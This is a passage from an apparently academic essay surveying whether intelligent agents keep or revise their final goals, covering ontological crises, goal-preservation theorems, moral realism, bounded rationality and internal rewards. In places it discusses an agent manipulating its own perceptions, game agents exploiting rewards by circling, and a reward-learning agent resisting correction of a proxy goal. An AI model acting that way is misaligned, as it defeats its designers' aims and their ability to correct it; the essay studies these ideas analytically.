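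Totschnig challenges the assumption that what an agent wants is separate from what it believes. An agent has to understand its goal through concepts, and it may replace those concepts as it learns. Suppose an eighteenth-century chemist had built a machine to remove phlogiston, the substance chemists thought burning things gave off, from the air in his workshop. If the machine went on to learn modern chemistry, it would discover that phlogiston doesn't exist. Totschnig asks whether we should read such a goal as the people who set it understood it, in which case nobody can achieve it, or as they would have understood it had they known what we know. On the second reading, the machine might pump in oxygen, because the chemist wanted air in which things would burn well.

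In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this predicament an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists. De Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics. Its new model doesn't treat atoms as clearly defined objects and may not include them at all, so the agent can no longer judge how good any situation is. It has to reinterpret its goal before it can make plans. People have similar crises, and LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the aims that depended on it.

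De Blanc also tried out a way of translating goals, using a very small world. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. For each cell *s* of the new corridor, the translation φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each cell *t* of the old one. The value of a new cell is then the average value of the old cells it might correspond to:

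$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{t} \phi(t \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(t)$$

To find φ, de Blanc's program looks for a pair of translations between the two models, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. If the agent translates its position into the old model, predicts there what a step to the right will do, and translates the answer back, it should get nearly the same answer as it would using the new model. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match. The program adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, and adjusts the translations until it can't reduce the total. Different starting points led to different translations, so de Blanc used the best of ten runs.

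In that translation the new right end corresponds to the old right end, and the agent goes where we would expect. The middle cell of the new corridor has no obvious counterpart, and the translation divides it almost equally between the two middle cells of the old one. This doesn't affect de Blanc's agent, but we can use the same numbers to work out what would happen to an agent that had wanted to stand in the third cell.

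| Original goal | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand in the third of four cells | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

In the original four-cell corridor, the third cell from the left was also the second from the right. These are two different cells in the longer corridor, and the agent never had to decide which of them it wanted. De Blanc's method sends the agent to the fourth cell and gives the third about half the full value. Another method could reverse these values, and the agent could not use its old goal to choose between the methods. De Blanc describes the approach as ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models.

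This is a difficulty for the argument that an agent will judge every new goal by its old one, since in such cases the old goal doesn't determine which new goal is better. Everitt and colleagues' theorem avoids this difficulty because their utility functions rank histories, and the agent can keep describing its perceptions the same way whatever it learns about the world. De Blanc mentions this solution but finds it unsatisfactory. We usually want a machine to change something in the world, and a machine whose goal concerns only its perceptions may manipulate those instead.

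Totschnig doubts that careful definitions would prevent the problem. Even the metre is defined in terms of light, a vacuum and the second, so a goal stated in metres depends on our physics being right. He allows that an agent might keep the same wording for its goal, but argues that if it decides what the words mean, it in effect decides what the goal is. How much freedom this gives the agent depends on how badly its old concepts fail. People still wanted to drink water after learning that it is made of hydrogen and oxygen, but Totschnig expects a superhuman machine's picture of the world to be much stranger to us than that discovery was. He admits that this is speculation.

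Having goals that are not too precise may even be an advantage. Häggström attributes people's changes of goal to confusion, but Human Iterations' *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) describes our imperfect utility functions as a feature that helps us survive ontological crises, in which our picture of the world collapses. The essay's evidence is that people come through these crises remarkably well. Another possible explanation for their resilience is that most scientific revolutions change little about families, meals and friends.

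### From "help people" to a career

A goal can need interpretation even if the agent's picture of the world never changes. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks what a machine should count when it sets out to maximise the number of paperclips. The machine would have to decide whether to include staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, and paperclips that would snap when used. It would also have to decide whether an ordinary paperclip still counts if the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, into more paperclips. Programmers could answer some of these questions beforehand, but never all. Petersen concludes that a machine with a complex final goal would have to learn what the goal is.

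But it is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal. If the machine corrects its goal because that goal falls short of some standard, then meeting the standard seems to have been its final goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot give us new goals unless we already have some other goal.

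Petersen's solution begins with Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's story who comes to care more about good cheer than about money. Even if Scrooge always wanted to be happy and merely found a better means, "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is hardly different from choosing an end. Philosophers such as Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins argued that much of our practical reasoning consists in making vague ends specific. Henry Richardson (1994) developed the idea at length in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*.

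At seventeen, the medical student wants to help people, but this doesn't tell her whether to become a surgeon, raise money for mosquito nets or play the cello in hospices. She might narrow it down to helping people she can meet, using a skill she can spend years improving. Doing that is still helping people, so she keeps her original end, though she could have made it specific in other ways. Richardson thinks such a choice is reasonable if it makes her ends fit together and support one another better. Any of them can be revised. If her work on the wards makes easing a dying man's pain seem a greater help than keeping him alive for another week, she may change her mind about what helping someone means.

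Petersen takes from this tradition the idea that coherence among one's beliefs and ends can be the standard for learning a final goal. Coherence has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to count as a goal itself. For instance, a machine that believed a certain alloy did not exist could not coherently want to make all its paperclips from it. This is a plausible answer to Hume's dilemma, but it leaves much undecided. The student could live coherently as a surgeon or as a cellist, so she could not choose between them on the basis of coherence.

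David Schmidtz (1994), in *Choosing Ends*, describes a different way of acquiring ends. He calls an end maieutic, from the Greek for midwifery, if it is achieved by coming to have other ends. The student may want a vocation. If she studies medicine only for that reason, she does not have a vocation yet, because having one requires caring about medicine for its own sake. Once she does, medicine is one of her final ends, even though she had a reason for acquiring it. Schmidtz's idea fits Bostrom's example of the person who decides to have a child and expects to come to love it. It also means that an agent can keep one end, such as having something to live for, while its other final ends change.

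In *Aspiration*, Agnes Callard (2018) considers a harder case, in which someone tries to acquire a value she does not yet understand. A student who takes up the cello has only a faint idea of what her teacher hears in Bach. She likes the sound and admires the teacher, but neither is a good enough reason for ten years of scales. The music itself may be, but she can't fully appreciate it yet. Callard says the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, which appeals partly to what she can value now and partly to what she hopes to value later. The student knows her present taste is inadequate, so she does not rely on it alone to decide whether the music is worth learning. Häggström's paperclip maximiser, by contrast, has only its present criterion to judge by.

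A defender of stable goals could reply that the student's goal was always to appreciate whatever good musicians appreciate. This reply partly raises the problem of redescription again. But the defender would also be conceding that the student could not have said at the start what that goal involved, and that learning what it involved changed what she cared about.

Vague ends weaken the argument for goal preservation. If the student's present goal is to help people, it may not rank the surgeon above the cellist or the reverse, so she loses nothing by that standard if she commits to either. Everitt and colleagues' agents never face such a choice, because their utility functions already assign a number to every possible history. Petersen accepts that some machines might have equally complete goals. A programmer might specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size to fixed tolerances, leaving the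 machine nothing important to learn. Petersen says we would still be in serious trouble in that case.

### Whether a goal needs a reason behind it

Totschnig's second argument, which he considers incontrovertible, is that a general intelligence would understand what goals are as well as what its own goal is. It would know that a goal has authority only if it serves some value, so it would adopt the goal we gave it only if that goal seemed valid by values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from each agent's own will. Totschnig expects that, on any of these theories, a machine would change its original goal once it found values in the source the theory names.

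The argument moves too quickly from knowing what a justification is to wanting one. A machine could write an excellent essay on the source of values and still have the goal of making paperclips. If values come from each agent's own will, the machine might examine its will and find that it wants paperclips. The Ethics Blog (2022) objects that Totschnig, who criticises others for modelling future AI on today's specialised programs, models it on an idealised human being.

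Totschnig's view also faces a difficulty if the machine does judge its goals by a value. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Dennis (2020) imagines a machine with a hierarchy of utility functions. It maximises paperclips for as long as this serves humanity, then decides that the world has enough of them and selects a new utility function for making something more useful. The machine has replaced one goal with another for a good reason, but serving humanity remains at the top of the hierarchy. Dennis expects Totschnig to deny that the machine is fully autonomous, but many people would say that it is, and Dennis sees no obvious reason to disagree. If Dennis is right, a machine with one complex and unchanging utility function could be as flexible as anyone might expect an autonomous agent to be.

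Dennis nevertheless rejects the claim that a rational agent will never do anything that changes its final goal. A perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world, so every real agent makes mistakes. It might avoid every action that it *believes* would change its utility function and still choose one that does. Real agents also use shortcuts, such as taking the first action that seems good enough or preferring a safe option to a risky one with a higher expected utility. Dennis thinks that such agents might sometimes change their goals deliberately. Tětek and colleagues' results give some support to the worry about mistakes. But an agent that loses its goal by accident shows no more intelligence in doing so than a person whose character changes after a head injury. These points count against the prediction that goals will stay fixed, but they give little support to the idea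 that revising them is a sign of intelligence.

Engineers may also never manage to build highly intelligent machines with clear final goals. Every practical design might be about as unsure of its ends as people are, and have to work them out through something like philosophical reasoning. Highly intelligent machines would then commonly revise their values, even though very few goals give an agent a reason to want them revised.

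### What moral truths would add

AlphaGo+++ lacked a standard of importance other than winning at Go. Moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, would supply one. Müller and Cannon suggest that those who deny that reflection could improve a machine's goals may be assuming that any goal is as good as any other, in which case we could not discuss whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he doubts moral realism yet discusses ethics almost daily. People can argue about whether their moral opinions are consistent, or whether they have overlooked somebody's suffering, without agreeing that morality is objective. But such arguments persuade only someone who already cares about consistency or suffering.

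Moral truths would change the goals of every sufficiently intelligent machine only if they exist, the machine can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If only the first two conditions held, the machine could know what is right without being moved to do it. The third condition is a strong form of moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. Kant thought that a more rational being would be better motivated to act morally, while Hume held that no belief motivates anyone without a desire.

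Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent favoured internalism and 45 per cent favoured the opposing view, externalism. The survey does not show how many held both realism and internalism, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

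Dung argues that even internalism would not guarantee a moral machine. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice about right and wrong but have no inclination to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to do what she recommends. They say that she is using moral words without fully meaning them. Similarly, if a machine told us that killing was wrong and then killed us, internalism would imply only that it had not made a genuine moral judgement. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

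One could object that a mind unable to make genuine moral judgements lacks some understanding, and so is not superintelligent. Dung answers that the professor lacks only the motivation, which is independent of her intelligence. This is convincing if she could understand everything about morality without being moved by it, but some realists would deny that she could.

The philosopher Peter Railton offers an empirical reason to doubt that morality and intelligence are so easily separated. As Dung reports, Railton points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that learning to respond to moral features of a situation depends on the same capacities as learning to respond to other features. If so, an engineer could not easily remove an agent's ability to respond to moral features without damaging its ability to respond to others. Dung replies that Railton's evidence concerns the ability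 to reason about morality, not the motive to act on it. That reply is weaker if responding to someone's pain includes being motivated by it.

Dung's own evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify. Designers can train systems to do very well on almost any reward function. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles endlessly because this earned points. Dung acknowledges that it is unknown whether such varied rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. Dung also allows that intelligence and final goals might be independent in machines but not in humans.

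Petersen tries to derive ethics from coherence alone, without assuming moral realism. A coherent agent must make plans that its future selves will carry out. Petersen illustrates this with Hortense, who does not care about pain she will feel on future Tuesdays (the philosopher Sharon Street adapted her from a man imagined by Parfit). Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she has to force her future self to go, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. A coherent agent would avoid this conflict by treating its later goals as part of the same project as its present ones.

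Petersen also argues that there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant for a machine that can copy itself. If the machine expects its descendants to share its project, it should see itself as part of the project of its predecessors, including the people who designed it. The designers' goals, in turn, are not sharply separate from everyone else's. A machine that tried to make all these goals cohere would be reasoning ethically, and would make paperclips that people could use.

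The weakest step is the one from descendants to predecessors. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to care what its descendants want, because this affects how many paperclips they will make. It can understand what its designers wanted without having a similar reason to want it too. Petersen also mentions Allan Gibbard's objection to earlier attempts to derive ethics from coherence, which is that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

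Häggström relays a suggestion from Armstrong that these possibilities can be ordered by how many final goals are stable, meaning that an agent that held one would keep it after further reflection. If the orthogonality thesis is right, almost any goal could be stable. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, only one is, and every sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually adopt it. There could also be an intermediate number, in which case an agent's initial goal would influence which one it settled on, or there could be none, and the agent would keep revising its goals for as long as it existed.

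## The view that limited agents need goals that hold but can give way

An agent that never stopped revising its goals would get very little done. Even if it reconsidered only its intermediate goals, such as which job to apply for or what to cook tonight, it could spend all its time doing so. Theorists of bounded rationality start from this problem and ask how firmly a limited agent should hold on to goals it has already chosen.

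### Why a limited agent needs intermediate goals

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, allow that an agent with unlimited computing power could perhaps recalculate, at every instant, which course of action had the highest expected utility. Such an agent would have no use for an intermediate goal like "get to the meeting". Its calculations would take it to the meeting if that was still the best place to be, and somewhere else if something better came up. An observer might say the agent was trying to get to the meeting, but the agent would not need to store that goal. It might still make promises, because other people need to plan around it, but it would not need goals to save itself thinking.

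Real agents take time to calculate, and the world may change while they do it. There can also be far too much to calculate. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, could go in about 10²⁴ different ways. A computer that examined a billion of these every second would need about 30 million years. Simon tried a different method on two positions. He looked for a clearly won position that might be reachable, found a move that seemed to lead there, and then checked the opponent's replies. This left fewer than 100 variations to examine in each case. The clearly won position is an intermediate goal. The player wants it only because it leads to winning, but can use it to decide which variations to ignore.

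### Settling for good enough

Simon noted that the classical theory of rational choice requires an agent to put a value on every possible outcome, rank all outcomes consistently, and know which outcomes will follow from each action, or how probable each one is. He knew of no evidence that people do this when a choice is at all complicated. He suggested that they often divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, and look for an action sure to produce a satisfactory one. He later called this satisficing.

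A man selling his house might decide that $15,000 is enough. Psychologists call this threshold his aspiration level. If buyers come one at a time, he has to accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next, so he never gets to choose between $16,000 and $25,000, even though he would prefer the larger sum.

His aspiration level can also move. Simon suggested that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. It can move without any change in what he wants. Suppose he will see three buyers, he has to sell to one of them, and each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. If he refuses the first two buyers, he must take whatever the third offers, which will be $15,000 on average, so he should refuse the second buyer unless the offer is at least $15,000. If he refuses the first buyer, he has an even chance of selling to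 the second for an average of $17,500, and otherwise he can expect $15,000 from the third. The average of these is $16,250, which is the least he should accept from the first buyer. His aspiration level falls from $16,250 to $15,000 and then to any offer at all, although he follows one policy throughout and always wants as much money as he can get.

A seller who does not know how offers are distributed cannot do this calculation. Simon's rule is useful because it requires so little knowledge that even this seller can follow it, by lowering his price when buyers disappoint him.

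March (1978), in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, took the idea further by arguing that rational choice involves two guesses, one about the future consequences of an action and one about what one will want when they arrive. The seller may get his $16,000 and discover six months later that he misses the garden. The medical student had to guess at seventeen what she would care about at thirty. If a goal depends on a guess about future wants, it makes sense to treat it as provisional. March also pointed out that our actions and tastes shape each other, and argued that being vague about one's goals is often intelligent.

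This explains human flexibility differently from Häggström, who put it down to confusion. Someone who leaves a goal open because she expects her tastes to change may understand herself very well. But March's second guess matters only to an agent that cares about satisfying its future preferences. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent judges the future only by its present utility function, so learning that it would one day prefer checkers would give it no reason to value chess less.

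### Plans that resist reconsideration

Bratman and colleagues wanted to design an artificial agent that could act sensibly without constantly restarting its deliberations. They based it on Bratman's philosophical account of intentions, in which an intention is more than a strong desire because someone who intends to do something has settled the question and now reasons on that basis. For example, once a woman has decided to read a certain book today, she has to decide whether to borrow or buy it. She can ignore any plan that would keep her from reading it, and can arrange the rest of her day on the assumption that she will.

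Her plan can leave a lot open, such as which way to walk to the bookshop and which card to pay with. Bratman and colleagues think plans should be partial like this, since nobody can foresee everything and details about the distant future are seldom worth working out. They also think plans should be stable, because a plan she reconsiders every few minutes will save her no thinking.

But she made the plan without knowing what would happen later, so it has to stay open to revision. The proposed agent therefore has a filter that discards options incompatible with its existing plans, and an override that lets some of them through. The agent compares those options with its plan before deciding whether to adopt them.

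Bratman and colleagues use the example of Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment, to show what can go right and wrong. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty screen by replacing its display tube, and brings a new tube.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Was this the right amount of thinking? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The contrast is off | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, it saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, the thinking costs more than it gains |
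| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | No, the thinking changes nothing |
| There is a spare tube of another kind, which is worse | Fits the tube it brought, without reconsidering | Yes |
| The spare tube is slightly better, and comparing the two would be easy | Fits the tube it brought, without reconsidering | No, it misses a worthwhile improvement |
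| The spare tube is slightly better, but comparing the two would hold up important work | Fits the tube it brought, without reconsidering | Yes, even though the tube is inferior |

In the last case, Rosie does something it would have rejected if it had thought about it, and Bratman and colleagues do not count this as a fault.

They argue that no design could avoid all the bad cases. If Rosie could tell in advance exactly when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, it might as well make the change without deliberating. A more sensitive override will miss fewer opportunities but waste more time. A designer can only find a good compromise for the robot's surroundings, and perhaps let the robot adjust the override if it notices that it is making too many mistakes of one kind.

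### When to think again

We can simplify Rosie's problem to a single comparison. Let *p* be the chance that thinking again will turn up something better, *g* how much better it would be after subtracting the cost of switching, and *c* the cost of the thinking. The agent should reconsider only if

$$p \times g > c$$

Suppose the chance of finding something better is 0.1 and the gain would be 20. Reconsidering then brings an average gain of 2. If the loss from reconsidering is 3, the agent should keep its present goal, and if the loss is 1, it should reconsider. The chance of finding something better would have to be above 0.15 to justify reconsidering in the first case, but only above 0.05 in the second. With these numbers, nine out of ten agents that reconsider will still keep the goal they had.

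Greater intelligence can change every term in this comparison. A more intelligent agent may think faster, so that thinking uses up 1 instead of 3. If nothing else changes, it will reconsider in cases where a slower agent would not, and will therefore switch more often. But it will probably also have made a better choice in the first place. If this reduces the chance of finding an improvement from 0.1 to 0.03, thinking again is worth only 0.6 on average, which is less than the 1 it uses up, so the agent should keep its current goal. A more intelligent agent may also notice excellent alternatives that a less intelligent one would miss, which raises either the chance or the gain. Because these effects work in opposite directions, we cannot tell from the rule whether more intelligent agents should switch their intermediate goals more or less often. That depends on whether their thinking gets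 faster by more than their first choices improve.

It also depends on the agent's surroundings. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024), reviews experiments in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes. Holes appear and disappear, so a better target may turn up while the agent is heading for another. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared agents that reconsidered at every time step with agents that reconsidered only after finishing what they were doing. The agents that finished first did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, while those that reconsidered constantly did better when it changed very fast. This is what the rule predicts, since in a fast-changing world a better option is more likely to have appeared since the agent last looked.

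Another difficulty is that an agent trying to follow the rule exactly would have to estimate the chance and the gain, and doing this well could take as much work as the deliberation it was supposed to avoid. Cariani therefore insists that whatever triggers reconsideration must take much less work than deliberation, and so must sometimes be wrong. He proposes that an agent should think again when an option is much better than its present goal in at least one respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. In Tileworld, this could be how many points a hole is worth or how near it is.

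This test would miss a hole that was slightly better in every respect but not much better in any, even if it was clearly the better target overall. That may be acceptable for a test that takes little computation. Bratman offers a more general answer, which Cariani quotes with approval. Habit mostly determines whether people reconsider a plan, and relying on habit is reasonable if the habits serve them well over time. A person with good habits will still sometimes stick with a plan she should have dropped.

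### Three uses of stubbornness

People often stick to their goals more than the gains and losses justify. They finish races with bad injuries and stay in a slow queue when the next one is moving faster. Psychologists often treat this as a bias. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2025), suggest that this persistence has three uses, each of which may benefit people over a lifetime even if it loses them points in the laboratory.

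Holding on to a goal can save mental effort. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne for dinner can ignore most of what the supermarket sells. She can also avoid switching between two recipes in her head, and she can ask her housemate to buy the pasta on the way home. If the shop has run out of lasagne sheets, she may drive across town to find some rather than make a curry. Holton and colleagues cite evidence that people are often flexible about means but rigid about goals in this way. They suggest that people may choose a goal by a quick method, such as picking a recipe that has worked before, and reserve careful planning for how to achieve it.

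Stubbornness can also protect her from temptation. People tend to value rewards much more when they are very close. A common formula for this divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay, so that a reward of size *A* that is *D* hours away is now worth

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + D}$$

Suppose the lasagne is worth 10 and a takeaway 6, and the lasagne will be ready two hours later than the takeaway. In the morning, the takeaway is eight hours off and worth 6/9, or 0.67, while the lasagne is ten hours off and worth 10/11, or 0.91, so she decides to cook. In the evening, at the shop door, the takeaway is worth 6 and the lasagne only 10/3, or 3.3. If she reconsiders now, she will change her mind. Once she has eaten, she may well wish she had gone home. Holton and colleagues propose that having a goal makes her less likely to notice the takeaway, and less likely to want it if she does.

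The rule for thinking again would lead her to a bad decision here. She should reconsider under the rule, because doing so takes almost no effort and reveals an option that seems much better. But the rule assumes that an agent judges at least as well the second time as the first, and at the takeaway door she doesn't. Making it easier to think again wouldn't solve this problem, though not every agent has it. If she discounted rewards by the same proportion for every hour of delay, her preference would never reverse as dinner time approached, and she would not need a goal that resists reconsideration to guard against that reversal.

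The remaining use of goals is to motivate people when the real reward is distant or abstract. Holton and colleagues take an example from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. People play football to get some exercise or spend time with their friends, but once the game begins they want to win. Trying to score guides a player from moment to moment, whereas trying to be healthy doesn't help him decide where to kick the ball. Children get similarly absorbed in building a tower of blocks, and then happily knock it down. For the student who took up the cello, the goal of getting through one difficult page by Friday may motivate her to practise more than the thought of what music will mean to her in ten years. The disadvantage is that people may keep pursuing the concrete goal when it no longer serves the value behind it, as when a footballer plays on with an injury that will keep him off the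 field for a year.

If people tend to stick to their goals, they need some way to abandon bad ones. Comparing the current goal with every alternative would remove the benefit of sticking to it. Holton and colleagues suggest that people monitor their progress towards the current goal and reconsider it when progress falls below some standard, such as the average they could expect from other goals. This would explain experiments in which people responded more to bad news about their own goal than to equally strong good news about another. The standard resembles Simon's aspiration level, except that the agent applies it to a goal it is already pursuing.

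Holton and colleagues expect an agent to benefit from firmer commitment when it has many alternatives, when information is hard to get, when it is likely to meet temptation, and when its goals rest on abstract values. They leave open whether people adjust their commitment in these ways. If people are just as stubborn where it does no good, "bias" may be a fair description after all.

### Giving a limited agent a different goal

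A footballer who cares about winning may get more exercise than one who thinks about his health during the match. Researchers in reinforcement learning have found a mathematical version of this. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) observe that engineers usually make the designer's goal the artificial agent's reward, and seldom ask whether the agent should share that goal. Sorg and colleagues argue that a limited agent will often serve its designer better if it has a different goal.

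Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), state the designer's task as an optimal reward problem:

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in R} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, E \rangle} \big[ F(h) \big]$$

Here *A* is the agent with all its limitations, and *r* is an internal reward from the set *R* of those the designer could give it. *E* is an environment drawn at random from those the agent may face, *h* is the history that results when the agent acts in that environment, and *F* is the designer's score for that history. In principle, the designer lets the agent pursue each possible reward in turn and keeps the one that leads to the highest average score. The set includes a reward that copies the designer's score, so the best reward does at least as well as that one and may do better.

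In one of their experiments, a simulated bird lives on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm is at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible in 10,000 steps. The bird learns from experience what its actions lead to, and can plan any number of steps ahead. But it can see a worm only when both are on the same square, and it keeps no record of which corridors it has already searched.

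Singh and colleagues gave the bird a reward with two parts. One was for eating, and the other was for taking an action it had not recently taken on the same square. If the bird had last taken the action there *c* steps ago, the second part was 1 − 1/*c*, so repeating an action after ten steps earned 0.9 and repeating it immediately earned nothing. They varied the weight of each part and averaged the results over 200 runs.

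| Internal reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The designer's own goal | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| The best combination found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms ate hardly any. Its model of the world wrongly predicted food in places where it had found food before, so it got stuck and stopped searching. Moving at random worked much better. The most successful bird got about six times as much reward for repeating an action after ten steps as for eating a worm. It ate about 376 times as many worms as the worm-only bird. Its reward for novelty kept it moving systematically from corridor to corridor, which made up for its poor memory.

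The internal reward only partly made up for the bird's forgetfulness. Sorg and colleagues repeated the experiment over 200,000 steps and added a bird that could keep track of where it had looked. That bird ate 0.1153 worms per step. The forgetful bird with the best internal reward ate 0.0745, about 65 per cent as many.

Sorg and colleagues also tried a version in which the bird could always see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. With no planning at all, the bird moved at random, so its reward made no difference. With a planning depth of eight steps or more, it could always plan a path to a worm, and no internal reward did better than the designer's own. At depths in between, a different reward helped, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would have. They conjecture that this pattern holds in general, and that an unlimited agent would gain nothing from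 a goal other than its designer's.

These are very small worlds, and the researchers included novelty because they expected exploration to help. They also found the best reward by running the agent repeatedly, which may be impractical in a more complicated setting. Still, the experiments show that an agent can do much better at a task when the task is not its main goal. The bird eats so many worms because it wanders, but a person watching it might conclude that it was bad at pursuing worms or had lost interest in them.

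The best reward for an agent may also change as the agent learns. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, describe a method for improving the reward during the agent's lifetime, and *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) covers rewards that the designer updates whenever the agent's behaviour changes. In one of its examples, the designer pursues a fixed aim by changing the agent's goal in steps, first penalising only the worst action and then, once the agent has dropped it, penalising the next worst as well.

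Novelty is one of the forgetful bird's final goals, though its designer regards it only as a means to worms. If someone gave the bird a good memory, it would probably waste time seeking novelty that it no longer needed for finding food. If the bird also judged changes to its reward as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would, it would resist a correction. A proxy that helps a limited agent can therefore hinder a more capable one, which may also be better able to protect the proxy from correction.

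### What the theory leaves open

Bounded rationality explains why an agent might hold on to some goals firmly and still be right to give them up. In each of its examples, however, whether the agent was right depends on a further standard, such as the money the seller wants, the repairs Rosie has to make, or the worms the bird's designer counts. Bostrom and Omohundro could accept nearly all of this as an account of instrumental goals and of the proxies that stand in for final ones. Müller and Cannon could accept it too, and add that an intelligent agent may also question what it wants the money for. The theory doesn't show which side is right, because an agent would need plans that it did not reconsider every minute whether or not it had one unchanging final goal.

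Simon complained that the classical theory "does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples", and his model allows an outcome to have several separate values instead of a single number. Someone choosing a job might set one aspiration level for the salary, another for the climate and a third for how pleasant the work is, and take the first job that meets all three. She can do this without deciding how much sunshine is worth a thousand dollars.

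## The view that capable agents have no single goal to keep

Suppose three jobs, A, B and C, all meet a job-seeker's standards. She ranks them A, B, C by salary; B, C, A by climate; and C, A, B by how pleasant the work is. If she goes by the majority of these rankings, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one, so whichever job she picks, another one beats it. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining separate rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Arrow had voters in mind, but Walasek and Brown (2023) apply the theorem to the competing values of a single person. They propose that people have no universal scale of value and compare options only by some particular value, which may depend on their current goal or state. If so, Arrow's theorem severely limits how rational one person's choices can be.

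The job-seeker might take A in the week her rent goes up, and B after two weeks of rain. She would have neither replaced one final goal with another nor kept a single goal throughout. On this view, most intelligent systems resemble her, and asking whether their goal is fixed or changing misdescribes them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly objects that utility functions leave out the possibility that some values cannot be measured on a common scale, and disputes that people or AI systems should maximise expected utility.

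### Abilities without a master goal

Much writing about the risks of AI assumes that an advanced system will have one fixed final goal and an outermost process that uses all its other abilities to serve that goal. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, calls this process a wrapper and asks why anyone should expect it. A machine might play chess as part of a plan to make paperclips, but the goal of making paperclips wouldn't help it win. For that it would need a routine that looks for checkmate, which would work just as well in a machine with a different goal.

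Human beings are nostalgebraist's main evidence. They became far more capable than other apes, yet their goals often change and they often welcome the change. A person can work out that she could get milk by winning a chess tournament, renting a car with the prize money and driving to the supermarket. She can plan this way in every part of her life without having a single goal that all her plans serve. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument does not answer this point, because it explains why an agent would protect a fixed final goal, but not how the agent would come to have one.

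*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that a training process that keeps adjusting a system to score better on some goal will remove the system's other goals, because each of them will sooner or later distract the system and lower its score. The more distracting a goal is, the stronger the pressure to remove it. The resulting system pursues the training goal at the expense of everything else.

This works only if the distraction lowers the agent's performance during training, and for a limited agent it may not. Singh and colleagues' forgetful bird caught the most worms when it cared more about novelty than about eating, so a process that selected birds by the number of worms they ate would have kept the distraction. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher then at Google, adds that the training goal is often not fixed either. In reinforcement learning, several models may train together,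 each changing what the others learn from. And people mostly use language models for tasks quite unlike the text prediction that developers first train them on.

### Many drives, each with its own trigger

A mix of goals could direct a person's abilities without a wrapper. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, describes human motivation as such a mix, implicit in how strongly different things reward us. Whatever reliably predicts a reward can become rewarding in itself, which is how people come to want money.

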